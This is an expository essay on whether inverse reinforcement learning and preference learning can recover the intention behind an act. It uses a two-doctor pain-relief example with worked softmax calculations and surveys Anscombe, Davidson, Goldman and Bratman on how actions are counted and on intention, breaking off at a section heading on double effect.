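# Can Reward Inference from Observed Behavior Recover the Intention Behind an Act?

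## The question and a worked example

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent values from what it does. An observer records behavior, such as a driver's routes or a doctor's prescriptions, and looks for a way of scoring outcomes that would explain it. Preference learning has the same aim, but the observer infers the scores from many choices between two options. "Reward inference" here means both IRL and preference learning. Engineers use both to give machines goals that nobody has managed to write down. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem as IRL since the 1980s under the name "dynamic discrete choice", and some psychologists use the mathematics to model how people infer each other's beliefs and desires.

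When people ask what someone intended, they usually want to know what the person was trying to bring about. Two people can do the same thing with different aims. For example, one doctor might give a dying patient a drug to relieve pain, while another gives the same dose of the same drug to end the patient's life. Can an observer who sees only the injections tell the doctors apart by inferring what each values?

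IRL began with a similar question. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), Stuart Russell proposed it in 1998 partly as a way to model human and animal behavior, where the rewards are hard to specify in advance. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first methods and named two uses: apprenticeship, in which a machine learns a skill by watching an expert, and finding out what reward a natural system is pursuing. They also found that any observed behavior is optimal under a large set of reward functions, a difficulty they called degeneracy.

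Degeneracy is a much bigger problem for the second use than for the first. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL, a route-preference function with 360 million parameters fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent, and it would have done so whether or not its parameters matched anything a driver had in mind. But a function that yields the right behavior for the wrong reasons would give the wrong answer to someone who wants to know what the drivers care about.

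### States, actions and noisy choices

Most work on IRL describes the agent with a Markov decision process. A state is a description of the situation, an action is one of the options open in it, and a transition rule gives the chance of each next state once the agent has acted. The reward function gives a number to each state, action or transition. Nobody pays the agent this reward; the number stands for how strongly the agent favors or disfavors something. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later, and the model treats the agent as seeking a high expected total:

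r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + …

A policy says how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and searches for a good policy. In IRL, as Arora and Doshi define it, the observer has the whole process except the reward function, and also has recorded sequences of states and actions. The observer must find the reward function that best explains those sequences.

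Real agents are not perfectly regular. Put a person in what looks like the same situation twice and the person may act differently, which a strict maximizer with a single best option would never do. The usual remedy is the softmax rule, under which the probability of an action rises with the exponential of its value:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) ÷ the sum of exp(Q(s, b)/σ) over every available action b

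Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, including both the immediate reward and expected later rewards. The parameter σ measures noise. As σ approaches zero, the agent nearly always takes the best option, and as σ grows, the agent's choice becomes closer to uniformly random. For a given σ, the probabilities depend only on the differences in value between options. With two options and σ = 1, each has probability 0.5 if their values are equal. The better option has probability 0.73 if its value is higher by 1, 0.88 if it is higher by 2, and more than 0.99 if it is higher by 5.

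Economists and machine-learning researchers explain the noise differently. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust explain, the agent always picks what is best by its own lights, but the observer can't see everything it cares about at the moment of choice. If the hidden part follows a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the agent's choices follow the softmax rule. In the machine-learning version, the agent earns a bonus for keeping its behavior random. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that both versions yield the same policy once the scales match, so no record of states and actions can be evidence for one over the other. In a small instance of the larger problem, the formula fits a person who acts on passing considerations that nobody else can see just as well as it fits a person who likes to be unpredictable, though the two are quite different.

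Preference learning uses the same rule. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a demonstration as a choice among all the ways the person could have behaved, and a comparison as a choice between two options. In each case, the probability of a choice is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the exponentials of the rewards of all the options. The best-known use of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes language models to people's judgments of their outputs. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) distinguishes it from IRL by its use of preference feedback instead of expert demonstrations.

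### Two doctors and one drug

Kang lists a health economist among the people who might want IRL. The economist watches physicians' treatment decisions and hopes to measure how they weigh risk against benefit. In a very simple case, a patient is dying and in pain. A drug will certainly relieve the pain and certainly shorten the patient's life, and every doctor in the study knows both facts. The trouble and paperwork of giving the drug lower the doctor's reward by 1, and doing nothing has a reward of 0. Everything happens in one step, so discounting doesn't matter, and the noise σ is 1.

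Doctor 1 values relief at 4 and the earlier death at −1. Doctor 2 does not care about relief and values the death at 3. The injection is worth 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 to doctor 1 and 0 + 3 − 1 = 2 to doctor 2, so each injects with probability e² ÷ (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 ÷ 8.39, or 0.88. The table adds doctor 3, who cares about relief as much as doctor 1 but minds the death much more.

| | Relief | Earlier death | Cost | Value of injecting | Chance of injecting |
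|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 4 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Doctor 2 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Doctor 3 | 4 | −4 | −1 | −1 | 0.27 |

Suppose the researcher follows one doctor through a thousand such cases and counts 880 injections. That record is equally probable whether the doctor is doctor 1 or doctor 2, and the same is true of every other record the study could produce. A researcher who started with odds of nine to one that this was doctor 1 should finish with the same odds. More cases would not help, since each new case has the same probability under both hypotheses.

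In the thousand cases, the odds of 880 to 120 correspond to a lead of about 2 for injecting. Since the cost is 1, the doctor's values for relief and for death must add up to about 3. That rules out doctor 3 almost at once, because ten injections in a row are about 140,000 times more probable from doctor 1 than from doctor 3. But the data cannot distinguish between pairs that add up to 3, such as (4, −1), (0, 3) and the pair for a doctor who is equally pleased by the relief and the death. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it, and partially identifiable if the data would only narrow it to a set. In this study, the sum of the two values is identifiable, but the values themselves are only partially identifiable.

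Preference learning does no better if it compares the same two courses of action. Suppose each doctor reads two case histories, identical except that one ends with the injection and the other without it, and says which treatment is better. If the doctors answer by the same values and with the same noise, each picks the injection 88% of the time.

A standard measure of success in IRL would not detect an error here. Arora and Doshi argue that an inferred reward function should be judged by how much value its policy loses compared with the agent's own policy, as measured by the agent's true reward function. If we attribute doctor 2's values to doctor 1, the resulting policy is doctor 1's policy, so the loss is zero. That score is right if the goal is to build a machine that reproduces doctor 1's prescriptions in this ward, but the inferred values are a badly wrong account of why doctor 1 prescribes.

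The example makes inference easier by assuming that the researcher knows what the drug does, what the doctors believe about it, what else they could have done and how noisy their choices are. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how analysts infer travelers' preferences from their routes, warns that analysts can infer payoffs from choices only by making assumptions of this kind, and that they can mistake the effect of a factor they leave out for part of the reward. If a doctor wrongly believed the drug was harmless, an analyst who missed the error would think the doctor did not mind the death.

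The drug is also hypothetical. Discussions of this case often use morphine, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* notes that it is a mistake to assume that opioids given for pain relief tend to hasten death. The argument only requires some drug that has both effects.

### Three gaps between an act and its intention

The two doctors have different values but behave the same way, and this gap between behavior and reward does not depend on the particular numbers in the example. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) observe that in a fixed environment, infinitely many reward functions may be consistent with a given policy. They also show that an observer who can vary the environment can remove much of the ambiguity. Theorists have worked out in some detail which features of a reward function can be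 recovered from which kinds of data.

**From reward to intention.** Suppose the researcher had each doctor's complete and correct reward function. Would that settle what each doctor intended? The IRL literature can suggest that it would. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018), for example, uses "inferring intent" to mean inferring the goal or reward function that best explains what someone did. Philosophers use the word more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intending to do something in the future, doing something intentionally, and the intention with which someone acts. The injection example concerns the third sense, which covers what the doctor gives the drug to bring about, whether as an end or as a means, but not a side effect the doctor only foresees.

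A list of values need not contain that information. Suppose two colleagues both value relief at 1.5 and an earlier death at 1.5, so that either effect alone would be enough reason to give the injection. One gives the drug to relieve the pain and is glad, without having aimed at it, that death will come sooner. The other gives it to hasten death and is glad of the relief. Their reward functions are identical. A serious objection is that such a pair may not be possible, because a difference in intention has to show up somewhere in what each would do or prefer. The numbers alone do not resolve this. The value of 3 that doctor 2 assigns to the death also does not show whether doctor 2 wants it for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as an inheritance, unless the model includes the inheritance.

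**From the act to its description.** The same event can be described in many ways. Doctor 1 presses a plunger, administers a drug, relieves a patient's pain and shortens the patient's life. Doctor 1 means to relieve the pain but not to shorten the life, so whether the act was intentional seems to depend on how one describes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler example, a woman who moves her head and may be agreeing with someone or shaking an insect off her ear. It credits the philosopher Donald Davidson with the idea that an action is something an agent does that is "intentional under some description." Philosophers disagree about whether doctor 1 has performed one action with four descriptions or several actions at once. Using IRL means taking a side in advance, or at least treating the matter as settled, because someone has to decide what the record will contain.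 In the health economist's data, the options are "inject" and "do nothing." If they were "relieve pain" and "do nothing," the columns would hold the same events, but a reader would come away with a different idea of what the doctors were doing.

### Why the difference matters

Two people who behave alike now may not do so later. Suppose a new drug relieves the pain just as well and does not shorten life. Doctor 1 has every reason to switch, but doctor 2 has none. An observer whose model fits the old record perfectly but assumes the wrong values will make the wrong prediction when the new drug arrives. Rawat and Rust illustrate the general point with a self-driving car. If engineers learn its reward function from city traffic without separating what drivers want from how city traffic moves, the car may do well in the city but badly on country roads.

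People also judge the two doctors differently today, before any safer drug exists. The traditional justification is the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defense. It holds that one may sometimes cause a grave harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even when one may not cause the same harm as a means to that end. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the case, a doctor may give a large dose to relieve pain but may not give the same dose to hasten death. The doctrine also requires the good to be in proportion to the harm, so a doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, however sincere the wish to relieve it.

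Some opponents of the doctrine hold that the difference between intending a harm and foreseeing it never has moral weight. Others accept that it can matter but doubt that the doctrine draws the line in the right place. The dispute extends to the law. According to den Hartogh, in *The Medical Exception to the Prohibition of Killing*, every country permits doctors, openly or tacitly, to use morphine for a dying patient's pain even at the risk of causing death. People usually explain this permission by double effect, an explanation den Hartogh finds flawed. But anyone who does judge the doctors by their intentions, whether on a hospital ethics committee or in a court, needs to know which doctor had which intention, and a thousand entries reading "inject" don't show that.

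## One act or several: how philosophers count actions

### The man at the pump

The modern debate about whether someone like doctor 1 performs one action or several began with G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). In Anscombe's example, a man moves his arm up and down with his hand on a pump handle, so he is pumping. The pump feeds the cistern of a house, so he is also filling the cistern. The water is poisoned, so he is also poisoning the people who live there. Anscombe asks whether he is performing four actions or one.

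Anscombe held that a man who poisons a household by pumping water performs one action, which can be described in several ways. In a passage quoted in Pfeifer's *Actions and Other Events* (1989), she says that moving his arm with his fingers round the handle *is*, in the circumstances, operating the pump, filling the cistern and poisoning the household. The descriptions differ in how much of the surroundings they include. For example, an observer would have to know what was in the water to describe the movement as poisoning.

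Asking "Why?" puts the descriptions in order. The man moves his arm to pump, pumps to fill the cistern, and fills the cistern to poison the household. Each answer gives his intention in doing what the previous answer described, and the last also gives his intention in the act under all the earlier descriptions. Anscombe accepted saying either that he has several intentions or that he has one, the last. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, gives the example of a teacher who types to prepare a handout and prepares the handout to be ready for a seminar. The typing and the preparing are a single action.

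The series can also break off. If the man did not know about the poison, he would answer "Why are you poisoning them?" by saying he didn't know he was, and his act is not intentional under that description. Anscombe also considered a harder case, in which the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care and was only doing his job. That reply gives no reason for poisoning anyone. If it is honest, the descriptions under which he acts intentionally stop at filling the cistern, or perhaps at earning his pay. He and the poisoner make the same arm movements and the same people die, so the two pumpers differ much as the two doctors do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* recounts that Anscombe also discussed a case like doctor 1's.

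### The light switch and the prowler

Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, sided with Anscombe, using an example from 1963. Someone flips a switch, turns on a light, illuminates a room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions.

He also pointed out that the descriptions matter because a reason explains an act only under some of them. The person flipped the switch because they wanted to turn on the light. Flipping the switch was the same act as alerting the prowler, but it is false that the person alerted the prowler because they wanted to turn on the light.

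The same goes for the word "intentional." Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain but does not intentionally kill Polonius, even though Polonius is that man and there is only one killing. If intentional actions formed a class, that killing would be both inside and outside it. The killing is Hamlet's act however it is described. In Davidson's view, an event is someone's act if it is intentional under at least one description. A person who deliberately empties a cup of coffee, thinking it holds tea, has performed the act of spilling coffee. If somebody else jogs the person's arm, the spill is not that person's act. A yes-or-no column headed "intentional" in a hospital database would therefore be unusable, because nobody could fill it in for doctor 1 without first choosing a description of what the doctor did.

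Davidson later drew a more surprising conclusion: "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." His example is a queen who moves her hand and so pours poison into the king's ear. Suppose the movement of her hand caused a second act, the killing. Then the queen would have caused herself to kill the king, and one could ask how she did it. The only possible answer is that she moved her hand. But that movement was already enough to kill him, so she had nothing more to do.

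### Goldman's tree of acts

Alvin Goldman rejected all this in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970). As Pfeifer explains the theory, a type of act is a property, such as mowing one's lawn, and a particular act is an agent's having that property at a time. If [x, P, t] stands for agent x having property P at time t, then

[x, P, t] = [y, R, t′] if and only if x = y, P = R and t = t′.

On Goldman's theory, flipping a switch and alerting a prowler are different properties, so the person in Davidson's example performs at least two acts. Anscombe notes in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, which includes the 1979 paper "Under a Description," that for Goldman even saying "hello" and saying it loudly are two acts.

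Goldman still needed to explain why these acts belong together in a way that flipping a switch and whistling at the same time do not. He proposed a relation called generation, which people usually express with the word "by", as in "the person alerted the prowler by turning on the light". Generation runs in one direction, and no act generates itself. If one act generates a second and the second generates a third, the first also generates the third. A generated act does not come after the act that generates it, since nobody flips a switch and *later* turns on the light. Goldman distinguished four kinds of generation.

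| Kind of generation | What links the acts | Goldman's example | An example from the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The first act has an effect, and the second consists in causing it | Flipping a switch; turning on a light | Injecting; relieving pain |
| Conventional | A rule makes the first act count as the second | Extending an arm from a car; signalling a turn | Signing a chart; authorizing a dose |
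| Simple | The circumstances are enough, without a rule or a further effect | Jumping 6 feet 3 inches; outjumping George, who jumped 6 feet | Injecting; giving the tenth injection of the day |
| Augmentation | The second act is the first, done in a certain manner | Running a mile; running it at 8 miles per hour | Injecting; injecting slowly |

Goldman drew the results as trees. In the injection example, pressing the plunger is at the root and generates injecting, which has two branches, relieving the pain and shortening the life. Neither branch generates the other, because the doctor does not do either one by doing the other.

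### Was the shooting the killing?

The simplest argument for Goldman's view follows directly from his definition. Suppose John pulls a trigger, the gun goes off, and the bullet kills Jim.

1. Pulling a trigger and killing someone are different properties.
2. Acts are identical only if they involve the same property.
3. So John's pulling the trigger and John's killing Jim are different acts.

Nobody disputes the first premise, but Anscombe and Davidson deny the second. Anscombe points out that the same man wrote *David Copperfield* and *Bleak House*, even though writing one and writing the other are different properties. Goldman needs an argument that does not assume his own way of counting, and he offers one about causes.

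1. John's pulling the trigger caused the gun to go off.
2. John's killing Jim did not cause the gun to go off.
3. Identical events have the same effects.
4. So the pulling and the killing are different events.

Davidson can hardly reject the third premise, since he proposed that events are identical exactly when they have the same causes and effects, so whether the argument succeeds depends on the second. Anscombe thought most of Goldman's objections frivolous, but she took this one seriously and agreed that "John's killing Jim caused the gun to go off" sounds bizarre. She attributed the oddity to describing the act in a way that applies only because of what happened afterwards. "The widow stuck a knife into her husband" sounds similarly odd, because she was not a widow until he died. The strangeness disappears if we say instead that the act that turned out to be the killing of Jim caused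 the gun to go off. Pfeifer adds that the argument is also awkward for Goldman. On Goldman's account the killing consists in John's causing Jim's death, but pulling the trigger also caused Jim's death, so it is hard to see how the two differ.

Goldman's third argument uses the word "by."

1. John turns on a light by flipping a switch, but he does not flip the switch by turning on the light, and he does not turn on the light by turning on the light.
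2. If the acts were identical, any relation between them would have to hold in both directions, and between each act and itself.
3. So they are not identical.

Anscombe's counterexample is the President of the United States, who is Commander-in-Chief by being President but is not President by being Commander-in-Chief, even though the two are one person. The word "by" connects descriptions, and the relation can hold in only one direction even when both describe the same thing. Pfeifer also doubts that the relation is always one-way. Goldman treated "in" as another way of expressing it, but a driver can signal in raising an arm and raise an arm in signalling.

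The most persistent objection concerns time. *The Individuation of Action* (2013) credits it to Lawrence Davis and Judith Jarvis Thomson, though Davidson had raised the puzzle in print in 1969. Suppose John shoots Jim at noon and Jim dies at midnight.

1. Jim's death came twelve hours after the shooting.
2. Jim's death did not come twelve hours after the killing.
3. One event cannot both have and lack the same property.
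4. So the shooting was not the killing.

Davidson first answered by denying the second premise. In his example, someone pours poison into a spaceship's water tank on Earth, and the traveler drinks the water on Mars and dies. Davidson accepted that the killing was over long before the death. Calling the pouring a killing means describing it as something that caused a death, and people rarely have grounds to do that until the death occurs. Anscombe gave a similar reply to Thomson, who had discussed Sirhan's shooting of Kennedy. A man does not become a grandfather until he has a grandchild, but no new man comes into existence when the grandchild does. Similarly, between the shot and the death it is not yet true that Sirhan has killed Kennedy, although the act that will turn out to have been a killing is already finished.

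By 1985 Davidson had a better answer. Arthur plants a time bomb in a suitcase, and the bomb later destroys an airplane. The sentence "Arthur destroyed the airplane" describes two events, something Arthur did and a destruction that it caused. A full answer to the question of when Arthur destroyed the airplane therefore gives both times, but he acted only when he planted the bomb. Davidson applied the point to a real case in which Thomas fought with Humphries, a fellow passenger on an Irish ship, and Humphries went overboard and was lost. Thomas's lawyer argued that the Irish court had no jurisdiction because the death had happened in the sea. The court rejected the appeal, and Davidson thought it was right to, since the crime was complete on board even though only the death that followed made it manslaughter.

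Some philosophers prefer a position between the two, and Pfeifer names Davis, Thomson, Monroe Beardsley and Irving Thalberg among those who seem to belong to neither camp. One such view gives acts parts. The killing starts when John pulls the trigger and ends when Jim dies, and the shooting is its first part. This fits the ordinary feeling that nobody has killed a man who is still alive, without requiring a separate act for every property. Its drawback is that John might be asleep at ten that evening and still be in the middle of killing Jim. Davidson had objected to a view of this kind in the case of the queen. He argued that her work is done once she has moved her hand, and that the idea that the killing continues confuses what a description mentions with what the event contains.

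Anscombe and Davidson can keep the one-act view despite these arguments. Its main drawback is that it makes some sentences sound odd. Goldman's way of counting can still be coherent. Anscombe suspected that he was talking about something else, and she compared a similar theory by Jaegwon Kim to the way people talk about probability. A throw of two dice that gives a 6 on one die and a 5 on the other is a single throw. But a bet on "a 6 and a 5" and a bet on "a 6 on die A and a 5 on die B" are bets on different events, in the sense that matters to a bookmaker.

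### What a data set decides in advance

The health economist has to label each case "inject" or "do nothing" and also choose the features, the aspects of a case that the reward function may depend on. The labels and features determine which descriptions of the doctors' conduct the economist can learn about.

If the only feature is the injection itself, the economist learns what injecting is worth to the doctor overall, but nothing about relief or death. With relief and death as features, the data determine only the sum of their values, as before. If the economist adds a third feature, such as the satisfaction of following hospital protocol, the data determine only the sum of all three. Each extra feature lets the economist ask about another description of the act without adding any observations.

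The choice of states matters too, because Anscombe's longer descriptions depend on wider circumstances. Suppose an engineer records the position of the pump handle and the level of the cistern, but not what is in the water. Both pumpers are then recorded as filling a cistern, and no amount of this data would let an algorithm represent one of them as a poisoner.

Miller (1975), in *Intentions and Consequences*, argues that any act has endlessly many true descriptions and that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions selects the correct one. We can ask only that a description be true and not misleading. Miller also argues that saying someone did something usually suggests they did it intentionally, even when the words do not strictly imply it. The label "relieve pain" therefore fails for doctor 2 because it is misleading, although it is true of every injection.

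The economist's evidence is the same whether Davidson or Goldman is right about counting acts. A model that leaves out the earlier death omits a description of what the doctor did if Davidson is right, and an act if Goldman is right. For Davidson, each injection is one event, and its value is the sum of the weights on its features. For Goldman, there are several acts, and the economist could give each its own reward: for doctor 1, 4 for relieving pain, −1 for shortening life and −1 for going to the trouble. The total is the same either way, and the softmax rule depends only on totals, so every possible record has the same probability on both ways of counting.

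An economist who followed Goldman would make separate entries for injecting, relieving pain and shortening life. When the drug always has both effects, the last two entries repeat the first in all 880 cases and add no information. They would help if the drug relieved pain in some patients and not others, and the doctors could tell which. But an economist who followed Davidson could record the same facts as features of a single act.

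Goldman's way of counting requires extra care in assigning rewards. His tree contains relieving the pain, relieving it quickly and relieving it before breakfast as separate acts. If each earned a reward of 4, doctor 1's total would rise with every detail added to the description. The economist has to decide which acts earn a reward, which is the same problem as choosing features.

### What the choice of view does change

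The choice between these views changes what it means to say that the doctors did the same thing. Two acts are *behaviorally identical* if they have the same description in the observer's record, and the doctors' injections are behaviorally identical on either view. But Goldman allowed mental states to be among the circumstances that generate an act. If someone dangles a line in the water while hoping to catch a fish, the dangling generates an act of fishing. By the same reasoning, doctor 2, who injects in the hope that the patient will die, performs an act of trying to kill the patient, and doctor 1 does not, so on Goldman's view they have done different things. Davidson would say that each doctor performed one act, and that only doctor 2's can be truly described in terms of that desire. A list of a doctor's acts that never mentions intentions could therefore be complete on Davidson's view,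 but it would leave out acts on Goldman's.

The views also differ about what a reward can attach to. A number attached to an event in Davidson's sense would stay the same however the event was described, but people want things under some descriptions and not others. Davidson imagines a naval officer who torpedoes what he takes to be the *Tirpitz* and sinks the *Bismarck*. There was one sinking, and the officer wanted it under the description "sinking the *Tirpitz*". On the one-act view, then, a reward function meant to capture what someone wants has to attach to properties of acts. This agrees with Davidson's account of acting for a reason, in which the agent has a favorable attitude toward acts *with a certain property*. Goldman ties each act to a single property, so a reward can attach to the act directly.

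Even the timing problem affects the reward an economist infers. Suppose the patient dies twelve steps after the injection, the discount factor is 0.9 per step, and doctor 2 values the death at 3 when it happens. At the moment of choice, the death is worth 3 × 0.9¹², or about 0.85. An economist who thinks the killing happens at the injection attaches the reward to that step and reports that the doctor values killing at 0.85. Another, who thinks the killing is complete only when the patient dies, attaches the reward to the death and infers a value of 3 from the same choices. As long as the delay is always twelve steps and nothing can save the patient in between, both economists will make the same predictions about whom the doctor injects.

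## Intention compared with desire, belief and foresight

Suppose the health economist has chosen sensible features and somehow learned exactly what each doctor values. Whether that settles what each doctor intended depends on what an intention is, and people use the word loosely.

A doctor's intention in giving a drug is the end or means for which the doctor gives it. A desire commits a person to much less than an intention does. Someone can want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing there is time for only one. Bratman (1984) points out in *Two Faces of Intention* that having both desires is not irrational, but intending to do both would be.

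Motives also differ from intentions. If we learn that a man cheated his son because he was greedy, Davidson says, we know the general kind of thing he wanted but not exactly what he was after. We can also know an intention without knowing the value behind it. We may know that James goes to church with the intention of pleasing his mother, but not whether he enjoys pleasing her or merely thinks it his duty. An intention doesn't have to be a plan made beforehand, since people intentionally wave to a friend without planning to. A person can also intend for years to build a squirrel house without ever acting on that intention.

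Foreseeing an effect means believing that it will happen. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) retells an example that shows how belief differs from intention. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him, writing down what the man puts in his basket. When the basket doesn't match his list, the shopper changes the basket, while the detective changes the list. Doctor 1's expectation that the patient will die sooner is like the detective's list. If the patient lives on, doctor 1 was mistaken about the drug but has not failed at anything, whereas doctor 2 has failed.

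### The reason a doctor acted on

In a 1963 essay, Davidson analyzed a reason for acting as a favorable attitude toward acts with some property, together with a belief that this act has it. He noted that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. A cook who wants to improve a stew, and believes sage would improve it, might put in sage while thinking it was parsley. In another of his cases, which is close to the injection example, someone who poisons Charles wants to save him pain and also wants him out of the way. Davidson says the poisoner could be wrong about which motive was responsible, so there must be a fact about which one was.

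The two colleagues each value relief and an earlier death at 1.5, against a cost of 1. One injects to relieve the pain and the other to hasten death. The economist's list of their values is complete and correct, but it shows only the reasons each of them had, not which reason each acted on.

An economist might object that the softmax model doesn't allow for a reason that someone has but that doesn't influence their choice. The model adds up all the values, so if it is right, both colleagues acted on both reasons. If a reason had no influence, the colleague would inject less often.

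| What moves the colleague | Value of injecting | Chance of injecting |
|---|---|---|
| Relief and death | 1.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 2 | 0.88 |
| Relief only | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Death only | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 0.62 |

The objection is partly right. An economist who already knew the colleagues' values could tell from an injection rate of 62% that one of the reasons had no influence, but not which one, because the rate would be the same whichever it was.

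Davidson answered that the reason a person acted on is the one that caused the act. Many philosophers at the time, influenced by Wittgenstein, denied that reasons are causes. They held that giving a reason explains an act by redescribing it and fitting it into a familiar pattern, as when we learn that a driver who raised an arm was signalling. Davidson agreed that reasons redescribe acts. But a driver approaching a turn could know that drivers ought to signal, know how to do it, and still raise an arm for some other reason. The act would fit the pattern in either case, so the pattern can't determine which reason the driver acted on.

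Another objection was that causes require laws, and no strict law connects wanting something with doing it. Davidson replied with the example of a hurricane, reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times*, that causes a catastrophe, reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody expects a law connecting events reported on page 5 with events reported on page 13. A law only has to cover the two events under some description, and for reasons and acts that description might be neurological. This defends the causal view but does not help the economist, because the laws that govern the difference between the colleagues may have nothing to do with relief, death or the value of either.

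### The climber and the wild pigs

The right desire and belief can cause a movement without making it intentional. Davidson imagines a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hand loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement they gave him reason to make, but he did not let go intentionally. Doctor 2 could have a similar accident. Once the needle is in place, the thought of what the plunger would do might shake the doctor so badly that a hand clenches and presses it, and the hospital's record would still read "inject."

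Philosophers call these deviant causal chains. Some go wrong outside the body, as in Daniel Bennett's example of a gunman who misses his victim by a mile but stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that, for an act to be intentional, the chain of events must roughly match the agent's practical reasoning, which in this case ran from trigger to bullet to body. Davidson was unsure whether this solved the pig case and certain that it did not solve the climber case, where the chain goes wrong between the desire and the movement. Requiring the desire and belief to first cause a wish to let go would not help, since that wish could also unnerve the climber. In 1963 Davidson had expected to be able to explain, without circularity, what it is for a reason to cause an act "in the right way," but ten years later he wrote that he despaired of spelling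 it out.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some causal theorists hold that an intention starts a movement and also sustains and guides it while it happens. The climber's movement would then not count as intentional, because the hand simply gives way. Critics doubt that anyone can explain the right kind of guidance without already using the idea of intentional action.

Some philosophers reject the causal approach. Anscombe denied that the relation between an intention and an act is causal. George Wilson and Carl Ginet hold that a doctor acts in order to relieve pain if the doctor intends that very act to promote relief. Alfred Mele objects that such an intention could have no effect while something else produced the movement. The encyclopedia's answer is that Wilson and Ginet are describing a basic way in which an act can be directed at an end, rather than a mental state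 that accompanies the act. Michael Thompson explains acts by larger acts already in progress, so the doctor is pressing the plunger because he or she is relieving the patient's pain. According to *Disjunctivism about Intending*, acting with an intention is either doing the thing intentionally or failing at it in some way, and no single mental state is common to both.

The economist does not have to choose among these theories. On each of them, something other than how much a doctor values relief makes it true that the doctor acted to relieve pain. The colleagues could therefore have the same values and different intentions even if Davidson was wrong about causes.

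### Settling on a plan

Bratman reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. He says people are planning creatures who decide in advance what they will do and arrange other things around it. An intention is typically part of such a plan, and it has several features that a desire need not have. It controls conduct, is not reconsidered without good cause, and leads the person to look for the necessary means. It should also be consistent with the person's other intentions and beliefs, because an inconsistent plan cannot coordinate anything.

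Bratman notes that people sometimes have to choose between options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive. Suppose two drugs relieve pain equally well. On Monday a doctor decides to use the first on Wednesday, orders it, and tells the patient's family. Another doctor with identical values decides on the second. Any correct reward function gives both drugs the same reward, so we cannot tell from it which drug either doctor intends to use. The softmax rule would predict that each doctor is equally likely to use either drug on Wednesday morning, even though both have already decided.

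The same kind of case is a problem for Davidson's later theory. He came to accept that people can intend to do things they have taken no steps toward, and he identified an intention with an unconditional judgment that the act is desirable. Bratman objected that people can choose between two options even when they know that neither is better.

Bratman's best-known example comes from *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), as quoted on Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* page. Terror Bomber and Strategic Bomber both want to weaken Enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, killing the children and terrorizing the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that this will destroy the school next door and kill the children. He has worried a lot about the deaths but concluded that the military gain outweighs them. Terror Bomber intends the deaths as a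 means to victory, but Strategic Bomber only expects them.

Bratman's pilots choose different targets, but two pilots can differ in intention even if they drop the same bombs on the same spot and destroy both buildings. Suppose each values victory at 10 and the children's deaths at −4. Each believes that losing the plant would be enough to make Enemy surrender, and that terror at the deaths would be enough too. One pilot plans the raid to destroy the plant, and the other plans it to spread terror. Their values and beliefs are the same, but only the second pilot intends the deaths. That pilot intends them despite giving them a negative value, so an observer cannot assume that people intend only the effects they like.

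Bratman also argues against what he calls the Simple View, that a person who does something intentionally must have intended to do it. In his example, an ambidextrous player plays two difficult video games at once, guiding a missile toward a target in each. The player knows that the machines shut down if both targets are about to be hit, so hitting both is impossible. Hitting either one earns a reward, so it makes sense to try for both. The player hits target 1 through skill, in the way they were trying to, and so hits it intentionally. On the Simple View, the player must have intended to hit target 1. Since the two attempts were alike, the player must also have intended to hit target 2. But it is irrational to intend two things that one knows cannot both happen, and the player has done nothing irrational. Bratman concludes that the player intended to try for each target but did not intend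 to hit either.

One reply is that the player intended to hit "one of the two targets" and intentionally did only that. Bratman answers that the sight of target 1 in particular guided the hand aiming at it, and that seeing that target hit ended the attempt. Hugh McCann objects instead that Bratman's view requires too many states that resemble intentions without being intentions. Someone who shares this worry can keep the Simple View by saying that the demand for consistency is sometimes overridden, as it might be for a player with good reason to try for both targets.

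The dispute affects how we describe Anscombe's pumper who knows about the poison but is only doing his job. She allowed that he might not be poisoning anyone intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on Bratman and Gilbert Harman, says that he poisons the household intentionally but does not intend to. If that is right, even a reliable record of what people did intentionally would not show what they intended.

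### Double effect and the problem of closeness

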